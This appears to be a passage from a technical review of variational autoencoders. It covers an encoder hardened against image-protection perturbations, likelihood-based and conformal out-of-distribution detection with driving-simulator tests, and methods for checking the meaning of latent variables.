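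Lee and colleagues tried to make the encoder resistant to all four. Their method, SRL-VAE, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion's encoder but not its decoder. For each image, projected gradient descent finds a perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel that makes the reconstruction as bad as possible. The encoder then learns to give the perturbed image a code that decodes to the clean original. A second loss term, the originality loss, keeps the codes of clean images close to those of the old encoder, because the diffusion model was trained on those. Training took about seven hours on four GPUs.

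They tested it on edits of 100 ImageNet photographs. The table compares edits of the protected pictures with edits of the same pictures without protection. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far apart two sets of images are, so a lower value means the protection had less effect. The CLIP score measures similarity, computed with a pretrained image-and-text model, so a higher value means less effect.

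| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, SRL-VAE | CLIP, original encoder | CLIP, SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

An FID computed from 100 images is imprecise, but the differences for PhotoGuard and Mist are large and consistent with the CLIP scores. The PhotoGuard perturbations were also twice as large as those used in training. Nightshade rarely succeeded against models that used the new encoder, even with clearly visible perturbations of 15/255.

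This experiment is also evidence that the encoder is a sensitive part of the system. Lee and colleagues replaced only the encoder, and most of the disruption disappeared, even for Mist, which also targets the diffusion model. They did not harden the diffusion model for comparison, so the experiment cannot show which is more fragile. Their editing tests used moderate added noise because they had observed that more noise can weaken the perturbations' effect by itself.

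The effects on clean images were small and mixed. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photos, the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions rose from 23.7 to 24.5 decibels, and the FID improved from 8.8 to 7.9. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, worsened slightly from 0.14 to 0.15. Without the originality loss, which leaves the encoder training only on perturbed images, the signal-to-noise ratio reached 26.6 decibels, but LPIPS worsened to 0.23 and the FID to 15.5. The reconstructions were thus closer to the originals pixel by pixel but looked less natural. Lee and colleagues' ablations do not include an encoder trained for equally long on unperturbed images, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

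The originality loss also limits robustness. On pictures protected by PhotoGuard, the original encoder's reconstructions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.7 decibels. With weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on the originality loss, the new encoder reached 21.8, 27.2 and 28.4 decibels. Lee and colleagues chose 0.01 as a compromise. They also trained a new diffusion model on each encoder's codes, and the generated images were almost equal in quality.

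An encoder that resists Nightshade also defeats the tools that artists and photographers use to protect their work, because those tools exploit the same weakness. Pictures already published with such protection can't be changed, so they are exposed to anyone who adopts a hardened encoder. An updated PhotoGuard might still protect new pictures by optimising its perturbations against the hardened encoder, but Lee and colleagues report no adaptive attack of this kind.

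## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and reporting uncertainty

A deployed model also receives untampered inputs that its training data did not cover, such as images from a car's camera in heavy rain. Claim (c) is that the likelihood reveals such inputs, and claim (d) is that the encoder variance indicates the model's uncertainty about them.

### Three signals and how researchers score them

The first signal is the likelihood. A VAE cannot compute log p(x) exactly, so researchers estimate it with the ELBO or a tighter bound. For the tighter bound, they draw K codes from the encoder distribution, average the ratios p(x|z)p(z)/q(z|x) and take the logarithm. This bound approaches log p(x) as K grows.

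The second signal is the reconstruction error, since a model trained on clothing should redraw a digit badly. Many monitors that check inputs at runtime use this signal, according to the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). The third signal is the encoder variance.

Each signal becomes a detector once the user sets a threshold. To compare signals without choosing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. If three familiar images have reconstruction errors of 1, 2 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones have errors of 3 and 5, the unfamiliar image has the higher error in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that unfamiliar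 inputs tend to get less suspicious scores than familiar ones.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the likelihood is the best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs if those inputs are spread uniformly over the input space. Real unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs of other subjects, are far from uniform.

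### Higher likelihoods for the wrong images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the likelihood on pairs of image datasets. They trained VAEs, PixelCNNs (which predict an image one pixel at a time) and Glow, a normalizing flow. They measured Glow's likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a more probable image.

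Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST averaged 2.96 bits per dimension on new clothing images and 1.83 on MNIST digits. When trained on CIFAR-10, it averaged 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on SVHN house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the unfamiliar images were more probable under both models. The same happened with the VAEs and PixelCNNs on both pairs, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not fix the problem. Glow trained on SVHN, however, did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

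Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, give the corresponding figures for VAEs.

| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension | AUROC of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | |
| | MNIST | 2.18 | 0.201 |
| | Single shade | 4.21 | 0.928 |
| | Random noise | 8.89 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | |
| | SVHN | 3.63 | 0.193 |
| | Single colour | 2.49 | 0.258 |
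| | Random noise | 5.98 | 1.000 |

The difference of 1.02 bits per pixel between clothing and digits adds up to about 800 bits over an image's 784 pixels. The likelihood does detect random noise, so a test on noise alone would make claim (c) look correct.

Reconstruction error is also unreliable on these pairs. Xiao and colleagues found that a VAE trained on clothing reconstructs digits surprisingly well, and that one trained on CIFAR-10 does the same with house numbers.

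### Why the most probable image can be atypical

Even a correct model can assign a high likelihood to an odd input. Suppose that in the true distribution of 28 by 28 images, each of the 784 pixels is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 (mid-grey) and variance 1. The density is highest when every pixel is 0, so a plain grey image has the highest likelihood, even though it would be an odd sample from this distribution.

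In a standard Gaussian over 784 pixels centred on a grey image, the grey image has the highest density, but samples look like television static. A sample's squared distance from the grey image is the sum of 784 squared draws that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √784 = 28. Its standard deviation is only about 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 25 and 31 from the centre. The log density falls by half the squared distance, so it is about 392 nats higher at the grey image than at a typical sample. Samples still don't fall near the grey image because the volume there is minute compared with the volume at a distance of 28. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore accept the grey image even with a perfect model.

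In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and others propose that the same mismatch between density and typicality occurs with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Their test flags inputs whose log-likelihood is far above or below the training average, which would catch the grey image. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) start from the same mismatch in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, and suggest that a likelihood test can fail even when the model is not badly calibrated.

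The two-sided test helps only when the likelihoods of the two datasets differ clearly. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) applied it to single images, using a modern normalising flow trained on CIFAR-10. The test raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.790. For celebrity faces, whose likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10, the AUROC was only 0.421.

### Simple images, shared features or a misfitted model

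Nalisnick and colleagues offer an explanation based on variance. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. In the Gaussian example, images with half the variance would have an average squared distance of 392 from the centre and a log density 196 nats higher than typical samples. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets, as this explanation predicts. The derivation relies on a rough approximation and covers only a restricted kind of flow, so it does not apply directly to VAEs.

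Image complexity is a related explanation. Bomatter and colleagues found that even within CIFAR-10, an image's likelihood depended strongly on its compressed file size, and simple images with constant backgrounds had the highest likelihoods.

In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure to low-level features such as edges. They trained one hierarchical VAE on clothing and another on digits, then compared the features each extracted from the same images. Features from the early layers correlated strongly, and those from later layers less so. If low-level features account for most of the likelihood and transfer between datasets, a model trained on clothing can assign high likelihood to digits.

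Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to errors in the fitted model instead. They argue that the typicality account requires the true CIFAR-10 distribution to produce images of house numbers occasionally. They find it more plausible that the distribution never does, in which case a perfect model would give these images zero density and detect all of them. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

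A model can assign unfamiliar images a higher probability than genuine ones even when its overall error is very small. Suppose the true distribution covers a million images equally, and a model wrongly assigns 0.1% of the probability to 100 images outside this set. Each of those 100 then has a probability of 0.00001, about ten times that of any genuine image. The average log-likelihood of genuine images drops by only 0.001 nats, and 999 of every 1,000 generated samples are still genuine, so neither sample quality nor held-out likelihood would reveal the problem. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-variable example in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0, although 0 is highly atypical of the data.

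Kamkari and colleagues object to this explanation in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024). They report that likelihoods also fail to separate unfamiliar images from images the model generated, which they consider inconsistent with a poor fit. They argue that unfamiliar images occupy low-dimensional regions, where the density is high but the volume is so small that the total probability is negligible. *Resultant* (2024) calls the cause unresolved.

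The dispute matters for claim (c) because the explanations imply different remedies. If misfit is the cause, a good enough density model would make the claim true, but if typicality is the cause, a better model would not help and the score has to change. Under either explanation, a threshold on the likelihood of an ordinary VAE is unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues prove that any score computed from a single input does no better than guessing on some unfamiliar distributions, even if the true training distribution is known. In their example, familiar data follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. Rotating every point about the origin onto one diagonal line produces obviously different data, but each point keeps its distance from the origin and therefore its density under the Gaussian.

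### Likelihood regret

The score proposed by Xiao and colleagues measures how much better a VAE could explain an input if its encoder served that input alone. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the input with the trained VAE.
2. Freeze the decoder and run an optimiser that adjusts the encoder to raise the ELBO of this one input. A variant adjusts only the input's μ and σ.
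3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first estimate.

The difference, called likelihood regret, should be small for familiar inputs because training has already fitted the encoder to similar ones. Regret raised the AUROC from 0.201 to 0.988 for digits shown to a VAE trained on clothing, and from 0.193 to 0.875 for house numbers shown to a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. It did less well on celebrity faces (0.714) and on the scene photographs in LSUN (0.691), whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10. Varying β between 0.1 and 10 made little difference.

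Restricting the optimiser to the encoder is essential. When it could also change the decoder, the VAE learned to reproduce any input, and the AUROC for digits fell to 0.124. The calculation took less than 0.3 seconds per image, on top of the initial likelihood estimate.

A later comparison in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) supports only one of the two variants. Adjusting the whole encoder gave an AUROC of 0.961 for digits, close to the original result. Adjusting only μ and σ gave 0.589, far below the 0.967 that Xiao and colleagues reported.

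Likelihood regret provides little support for claim (c). With the decoder frozen, log p(x) cannot change, so it cancels out of the difference between the two ELBOs, leaving only the encoder's approximation error. The detector works because the encoder approximates the posterior poorly on unfamiliar inputs, while the model still assigns those inputs higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

### Ratios between the layers of a hierarchical VAE

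Havtorn and colleagues use the layers of a hierarchical VAE to remove the influence of low-level features. They compute the ELBO twice. The first time, the encoder infers every layer from the image. The second time, it infers only the upper layers, and the model draws the lowest k from its prior, given the layers above. The decoder then rebuilds the image from its general content and details typical of the training data. The score is the first ELBO minus the second.

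Their larger model, a ten-layer VAE called BIVA, shows the effect on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers in SVHN. When the encoder infers every layer, CIFAR-10 takes 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN only 2.35. When the lowest two layers are drawn from the prior instead, CIFAR-10 takes 19.7 and SVHN 25.1. The score is the difference between the two results for each dataset, and it is correctly higher for the unfamiliar SVHN images (about 22.8) than for the familiar CIFAR-10 images (about 16.2). As with regret, log p(x) cancels in the subtraction and only encoder errors remain.

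The AUROC was 0.891 for this pair. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, a three-layer model reached 0.984, compared with 0.268 using its plain ELBO. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Havtorn and colleagues reported results at the k that gave the highest AUROC on each unfamiliar dataset, and a user who doesn't know what inputs to expect could not choose k this way. They propose comparing each new input with familiar ones at every k. They also expect the score to fail on inputs that differ from the training data only in low-level statistics.

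### Comparison with other detectors

The table compares these methods with detectors that do not use a VAE. Most of the figures for the other detectors come from a compilation by Havtorn and colleagues.

| Detector | Extra requirement | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, likelihood | None | 0.201 | 0.193 |
| VAE, likelihood regret | Optimisation for each input | 0.988 | 0.875 |
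| Hierarchical VAE, ratio | Choice of k | 0.984 | 0.891 |
| PixelCNN, ratio to a background model | Second model, trained on perturbed images | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Glow, corrected for file size | Suitable compression method | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| Flow, test of the noise (2026) | None | | 0.946 |
| Classifier, distance between features | Class labels | 0.986 | 0.991 |

The VAE methods come close to the others on the first pair and trail them on the second. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and training. Zhang and colleagues point out that classifier-based detectors also have a weakness, because they rely on how a classifier behaves on inputs unlike any it has seen, which is the problem detection is meant to solve.

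Corrections designed for other models do not carry over to VAEs. Xiao and colleagues found that the likelihood ratio to a background model scored 0.265 on house numbers when both models were VAEs. The correction for file size scored 0.912 on house numbers but 0.032 on random noise. A VAE's likelihoods differ less between datasets than Glow's do, so the large file size of a noise image outweighs its low likelihood.

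The 2026 flow detector, by Bomatter and colleagues, replaces the likelihood with a statistical test. A flow turns each CIFAR-10 image into 3,072 numbers, which for familiar images should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The detector checks whether the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution and whether they are free of repeating patterns, and uses whichever result is more abnormal. On celebrity faces it still scored only 0.671. Bomatter and colleagues also warn that the way images are resized can change the results. An earlier detector separated CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged, apparently by detecting blur. When the larger images were shrunk, its AUROC was 0.502.

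Testing a VAE's code in a similar way is harder because unfamiliar images can have ordinary codes. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) compared the likelihoods of codes from a VAE trained on MNIST and found so much overlap between digits and other images that detection was almost impossible. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, however, Glazunov (2025) found that unfamiliar inputs mostly landed in "holes", regions of the latent space that familiar inputs leave empty, and used this to build a detector.

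Two other recent methods change the VAE itself. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, vary how they divide a fixed number of latent variables among the layers, with each layer r times the size of the one below. With 224 variables and three layers, r = 0.1 gives layers of 202, 20 and 2, and r = 0.5 gives 128, 64 and 32. They report that tuning r consistently improved detection, and that the best value for a training dataset worked across different unfamiliar datasets. They prove that a best ratio exists but not what it is, so users have to find it by experiment. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, surround learned prototypes with a region of familiar codes and combine this with the reconstruction error. They report better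 results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on railway data.

### Encoder and decoder variances away from the training data

Even a perfectly calibrated encoder variance may fail to reveal an unfamiliar input. In the linear VAE that Lucas and colleagues analysed, the posterior variance of a latent variable is the noise variance divided by the data variance along its component, so it does not depend on the input. If the data variance is 25 times the noise variance, the encoder's standard deviation σ is 0.2 for both a typical image and one a thousand times further from the average. This σ is correct because it describes how well different codes fit the input relative to one another, not whether any of them fits well.

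In a nonlinear VAE, σ can vary between inputs, but training gives little reason to trust it on unfamiliar ones. The ELBO is optimised only on the training inputs, as Cemgil and colleagues pointed out when discussing attacks, so the network extrapolates σ for all others.

Likelihood regret provides indirect evidence of poor calibration. In the variant that adjusts only μ and σ, a large gain means that the encoder's original Gaussian was a poor approximation of the posterior. Xiao and colleagues found larger gains on unfamiliar images, although the weak result in the 2022 comparison makes this less certain. The gain also doesn't separate the error in σ from the error in μ. None of the detection studies described here compares σ with the actual error on unfamiliar inputs, which would test claim (d) directly.

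Many decoders use a fixed variance, which is the same for every input. A decoder that learns its variance receives only the code, so an unfamiliar image with an ordinary code gets an ordinary variance. A user can check calibration by dividing each squared reconstruction error by the variance predicted for that pixel. The ratios should average about 1. If the decoder predicts a variance of 0.01 and the errors are typically 0.3, the average is 9 and the decoder is badly overconfident.

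Neither variance reflects uncertainty about the network's weights. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many different weights fit the training data about equally well, so a single set gives unreliable likelihoods on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can train several models, or sample several sets of weights, and treat disagreement between their likelihoods as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Results have been inconsistent. In results compiled by Havtorn and colleagues, a score that penalises disagreement reached 0.766 with five VAEs on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and 1.000 with five Glow models on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues obtained only 0.332 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with their own flow models.

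### From a score to a controlled false-alarm rate

Conformal prediction can turn any of these scores into a detector with a known false-alarm rate. The user sets aside a calibration set of familiar inputs that the model did not train on and records their scores. The p-value of a new input is the share of calibration scores at least as high as its own. If 51 of 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.025. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.01.

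If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. This holds however poor the model is, but a poor score leads to more missed detections. For example, a conformal threshold on the likelihood from the CIFAR-10 VAE would give the intended false-alarm rate but still accept most images of house numbers.

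The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the calibration inputs and the new input does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but video frames do not, because each resembles the one before. A false alarm rate of 1% per frame would also be too high for many vehicles, since at 20 frames per second it means one false alarm every five seconds on average.

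Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the VAE's sampling to gather more evidence from each frame. Their monitor draws N codes for a frame, decodes them and computes a p-value from each reconstruction error. It then combines the p-values into

M = ∫ (ε p₁^(ε−1)) × … × (ε p_N^(ε−1)) dε, with ε running from 0 to 1

M becomes large only if many p-values are small. At ε = 0.5, for example, a p-value of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5 and a p-value of 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.71. Ten factors of 5 multiply to almost ten million, while ten factors of 0.71 multiply to 0.03. At each frame, the monitor adds log M to a running total and subtracts a constant δ, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold τ.

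Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the N reconstructions are exchangeable, which would make the p-values independent and uniform for familiar frames. However, the monitor compares every reconstruction with the same frame, so a familiar frame that is hard to reconstruct lowers all the p-values together. In one of their familiar episodes, a speed-limit sign had this effect, and M rose until the car passed it. The conformal guarantee therefore does not extend to the final alarm, whose error rate depends on δ and τ. The researchers chose these values using a search that aimed for an average delay below 25 frames.

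### Tests in simulated driving

One test of the monitor used an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. A neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller applied the brakes. The network and the VAE were trained with rain settings between 0 and 20. In one episode with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the cars collided.

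The evaluation used 200 episodes, and the rain rose above 20 in 92 of them. For comparison, Cai and Koutsoukos built a second monitor with deep support vector data description (SVDD), a network that learns to map familiar images close to a single point and uses an image's distance from that point as its score. This monitor combines p-values from the last N frames instead of from N samples. The table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms for each N.

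| Monitor | N | False alarms | Missed | Average delay | Median time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.99 s | 19 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s | 37 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.92 s | 75 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 1.04 s | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 s | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s | 2 ms |

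Both monitors detected the heavier rain in every episode, but the samples are too small to rule out occasional errors. With no false alarms in 108 episodes, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3% per episode at 95% confidence. The delay of 0.93 seconds is also substantial, because a car that starts at 90 to 100 km/h covers about 25 metres in that time before braking. Part of the delay arose because the rain increased gradually, so the first frames with rain above 20 looked much like familiar ones.

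The VAE had no clear advantage over SVDD and was much slower. With 20 samples, it took longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames, so it could not have run in real time.

In a second test, an attacker painted black lines on the road to steer a self-driving controller off course. Both monitors had trained on 506 images, none of which showed such lines. Cai and Koutsoukos report that their approach detected the lines in all 105 episodes, including the 36 in which the car did not crash. They give no false-alarm rate for this test and leave open whether an attacker could design lines that steer the car off course without being detected.

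## Checking what a latent variable means when the true factors are unknown

Disentanglement scores require a list of the true factors, which real data lack. Researchers have therefore tested interpretations of latent variables by watching people use the variables, by changing values inside the network, and by retraining the model to see whether the same variables reappear.

### Sliders instead of pictures

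*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests interpretability with a puzzle. A participant sees two images that the decoder produced from different codes. The first image has a slider for each latent variable, and the participant moves the sliders until that image matches the second. A puzzle counts as solved at 90% agreement on synthetic data and 75% on handwritten digits, and participants may skip it after 30 or 45 seconds. Someone who knows that one slider moves the shape and another enlarges it should finish quickly.

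Ross and colleagues compared three models on two synthetic datasets, dSprites and Sinelines. Sinelines consists of curves that are each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. The models were a deterministic autoencoder, an ordinary VAE and a model whose five sliders controlled the true factors. The researchers recruited 90 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Fifteen did the slider puzzles for dSprites, 15 did them for Sinelines, and the other 60 did a comparison task based on pictures. Another 105 workers, 15 per model, solved puzzles with models trained on MNIST. Thirteen students thought aloud while they worked.

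The table covers the models with five latent variables. InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network designed for disentanglement. The semi-supervised β-TCVAE has an extra variable, learned from labels, that selects the digit.

| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Puzzles solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Deterministic autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
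| | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Deterministic autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Deterministic autoencoder | | | 38% | 5.6 |
| | VAE | | | 40% | 5.9 |
| | InfoGAN | | | 51% | 5.7 |
| | β-TCVAE | | | 62% | 5.0 |
| | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | | | 73% | 3.4 |

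On the synthetic data, the disentanglement scores ranked the models in the same order as the share of puzzles solved. This is weak evidence that the scores predict human performance, because there were only three models per dataset and one of them was perfect by construction. The difference between the deterministic autoencoder and the true factors was statistically clear, but the VAE's differences from the other two were only marginal.

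The scores also did not predict how hard people would find a model. Both VAEs had a DCI disentanglement of 0.40, yet participants rated one at 6.2 for difficulty and the other at 4.1. A student's comments suggest that the difference came from what the sliders controlled. On dSprites, two of the VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, mixing horizontal and vertical position much as a rotated latent space would. On Sinelines, one slider controlled the line's slope and another its height.

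MNIST has no list of true factors, so nobody could compute the scores for it. The ordinary VAE did no better than the deterministic autoencoder, which counts against the idea that the prior alone makes latent variables readable. The β-TCVAE and its semi-supervised version did better, but Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, and only some of the differences between the semi-supervised model and the autoencoder passed the strict threshold needed for that many tests. Students also said the semi-supervised model was easy largely because they could choose the digit directly, an advantage that came from labels.

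The labels that students typed next to the sliders show more directly what they understood. For one slider of the semi-supervised model, they wrote "rotate", "Rotation", "LR Skew" and "ccw" (counterclockwise). For one slider of the β-TCVAE, they wrote "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0". Several students gave this second slider a meaning, but the meanings differed.

The comparison task resembled the usual practice of judging traversal pictures. Participants saw an image and guessed whether a hidden latent variable was low, medium or high, using either traversals or sample images sorted by level. Neither version clearly distinguished the models. With sorted samples from Sinelines, participants answered 81% of questions correctly for the deterministic autoencoder but only 65% for the true factors. Students said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the variable did. This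 was easy for the autoencoder because its samples within each level looked so alike. It was harder for a true factor such as phase, which looks the same at both ends of its range.

Layout also affected how well workers recognised what a variable meant. In the dSprites traversals, they almost always recognised vertical position but struggled with horizontal position, apparently because the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures. Ross and colleagues drew their examples at random. A paper that instead prints a few hand-picked traversals adds another source of error, because readers don't see the images on which the same variable behaved differently.

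The slider puzzles test only the decoder, because every target is an image that the decoder can produce. A fully collapsed VAE would pass immediately, since all its images are the same. Good performance therefore shows that people can learn to control the decoder, but not that the encoder assigns the right values to real images or that a slider labelled "thickness" corresponds to a cause of the data. The task also becomes hard to manage with dozens of sliders. The participants were workers and students judging familiar shapes, and specialised data, such as electrocardiograms, whose factors clinicians have tried to name, would need experts.

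### Altering values inside the network

An intervention replaces the participant's judgement with a measurement. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, describe four kinds:

- An input intervention changes one property of the input and records which latent variables respond.
- A latent intervention is a latent traversal that also measures how much the output changes.
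- Activation patching runs the network on two inputs and copies the activation of one unit from the first run into the second. Any change in the output is due to that unit.
- Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output travels through a particular component.

Two numbers summarise the effect of a latent intervention. Effect strength is the average size of the change in the output. Specificity is higher when the change is concentrated in a few outputs, and the 2025 framework defines it as 1 divided by the entropy of the change across outputs. If a latent variable affects four pixels equally, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, and the specificity is 0.72. If it affects 100 pixels equally, the specificity is 0.22. Across 90 training runs on five image datasets, no kind of VAE was best on every dataset.

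Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, asked whether such findings carry over to tabular data. They trained five kinds of VAE, with three seeds per dataset, on dSprites and four tabular datasets covering incomes, credit defaults, bank marketing and wines, which gave 75 models with ten latent variables each. They also changed the sweep, moving each latent variable by up to three of its own standard deviations instead of from −3 to 3. If a variable's codes all lie within 0.3 of zero, a sweep to 3 mostly measures how the decoder reacts to codes it never receives.

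The table compares an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE at β = 4. The last column gives the β-VAE's reconstruction error divided by the ordinary VAE's.

| Data | Effect strength, VAE | Effect strength, β-VAE | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 1.99 |
| Credit defaults | 0.160 | 0.087 | 2.13 |
| Bank marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 2.66 |
| Wines | 0.173 | 0.056 | 2.40 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 1.06 |

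The β-VAE lost little on dSprites, but on the income data, moving any of its latent variables barely changed the output. A practitioner who chose the model for its reputation on images would have had nothing to interpret. Roy and colleagues conclude that guidance from images does not transfer to tables. They attribute the collapse to table columns being less redundant, which leaves the model less information it can discard without harm.

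The collapse may have a simpler explanation. If the reconstruction term is a sum over outputs, it adds up 4,096 pixels for an image but only 11 to about 100 columns for a table, so the same β weighs more heavily on the table. The researchers tested no other value of β, and a smaller one might have avoided the collapse. They also acknowledge that their image results come only from dSprites, which is not very representative of photographs.

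Modularity measures how far each latent variable responds to a single group of features, such as the demographic columns. It averages 0.092 on tables and 0.125 on dSprites, so it is 26% lower on tables, although the paper's abstract describes it as about 50% lower. Assigning features to groups at random still gave an average of 0.080 over all 75 models, compared with 0.099 for the meaningful groups, so most of the score doesn't depend on what the groups mean.

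Specificity was the best predictor of how useful the codes would be for classification. Its correlation with the AUROC of a simple classifier trained on the codes was 0.46, or about 21% of the variance. Modularity and the mutual information gap did not correlate significantly with classifier performance. Specificity was also negatively correlated with robustness (−0.54).

The correlation of 0.46 is modest and was calculated across models from five datasets. The datasets differ in how easily a classifier can predict their labels and in how many outputs an effect can spread over, so some of the correlation may reflect these differences. Only correlations within each dataset would show whether it is worthwhile to choose the more specific of two models for the same table. Effect strength had a correlation of −0.89 with reconstruction error, so a weak effect may just be a sign of a poor model.

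Mediation analysis failed because the encoder's layers form a single chain. The analysis measured how much of an effect passes through a layer by changing the input while freezing that layer at its original values. In a single chain, freezing any layer blocks the whole signal, so the measured share was close to 100% for every layer and did not show where in the network the computation happens.

Intervening on a latent variable can establish cause and effect inside the network, which correlations between codes and features cannot, but it doesn't show what the variable should be called. People decided which columns counted as "demographics" or "employment", and a latent variable that alters only those columns may still combine several real causes. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) avoids labels by measuring how much a latent intervention changes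 the semantic content of a sample. The method relies on latent variables that already align to some degree with meaningful directions, and its experiments used only synthetic data.

### Agreement between training runs

If an interpretation of a latent variable holds for one random seed but not another, it is a product of chance in training. This is hard to check because the variable that was z₁ in one run may appear as −z₄ in another, or be mixed with other latent variables. Reordering and sign changes don't alter what a variable means, but mixing does.

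In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) introduced unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), a score based on agreement between runs. They assume that disentangled models of the same data resemble one another, while entangled models differ from one another. To compare two models, they measure how strongly each latent variable in one is related to each latent variable in the other, ignoring signs. The score is high if every informative variable is strongly related to exactly one variable in the other model.

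The simplest version measures the relation by correlation. For each variable, the method squares the largest correlation and divides it by the sum of all the variable's correlations. If two runs on the disc images both separate position from size, each variable has correlations of 1 and 0, and the score is 1. If the second run's axes are rotated by 45°, both correlations are about 0.71, and the score falls to 0.5/1.42, or about 0.35.

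Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, many of them from the benchmark of Locatello and colleagues. On dSprites and Shapes3D, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four scores that use the true factors, or 0.60 when the comparison was across all settings. Those four scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. UDR also had a correlation of 0.8 with the fairness of later classifiers. UDR is an improvement because Locatello and colleagues had found no label-free quantity that reliably identified good models, but it requires many training runs.

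The method can't identify a single good model among bad ones, because each model's score depends on the other models in the comparison. It also doesn't penalise models for missing some factors, and such models often score higher than models that capture all of them.

Different runs can also agree on the wrong variables. In the lamp and paint example, they should all learn the same two mixtures of the causes, and UDR would score them highly.

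### Averaging aligned runs with bfVAE

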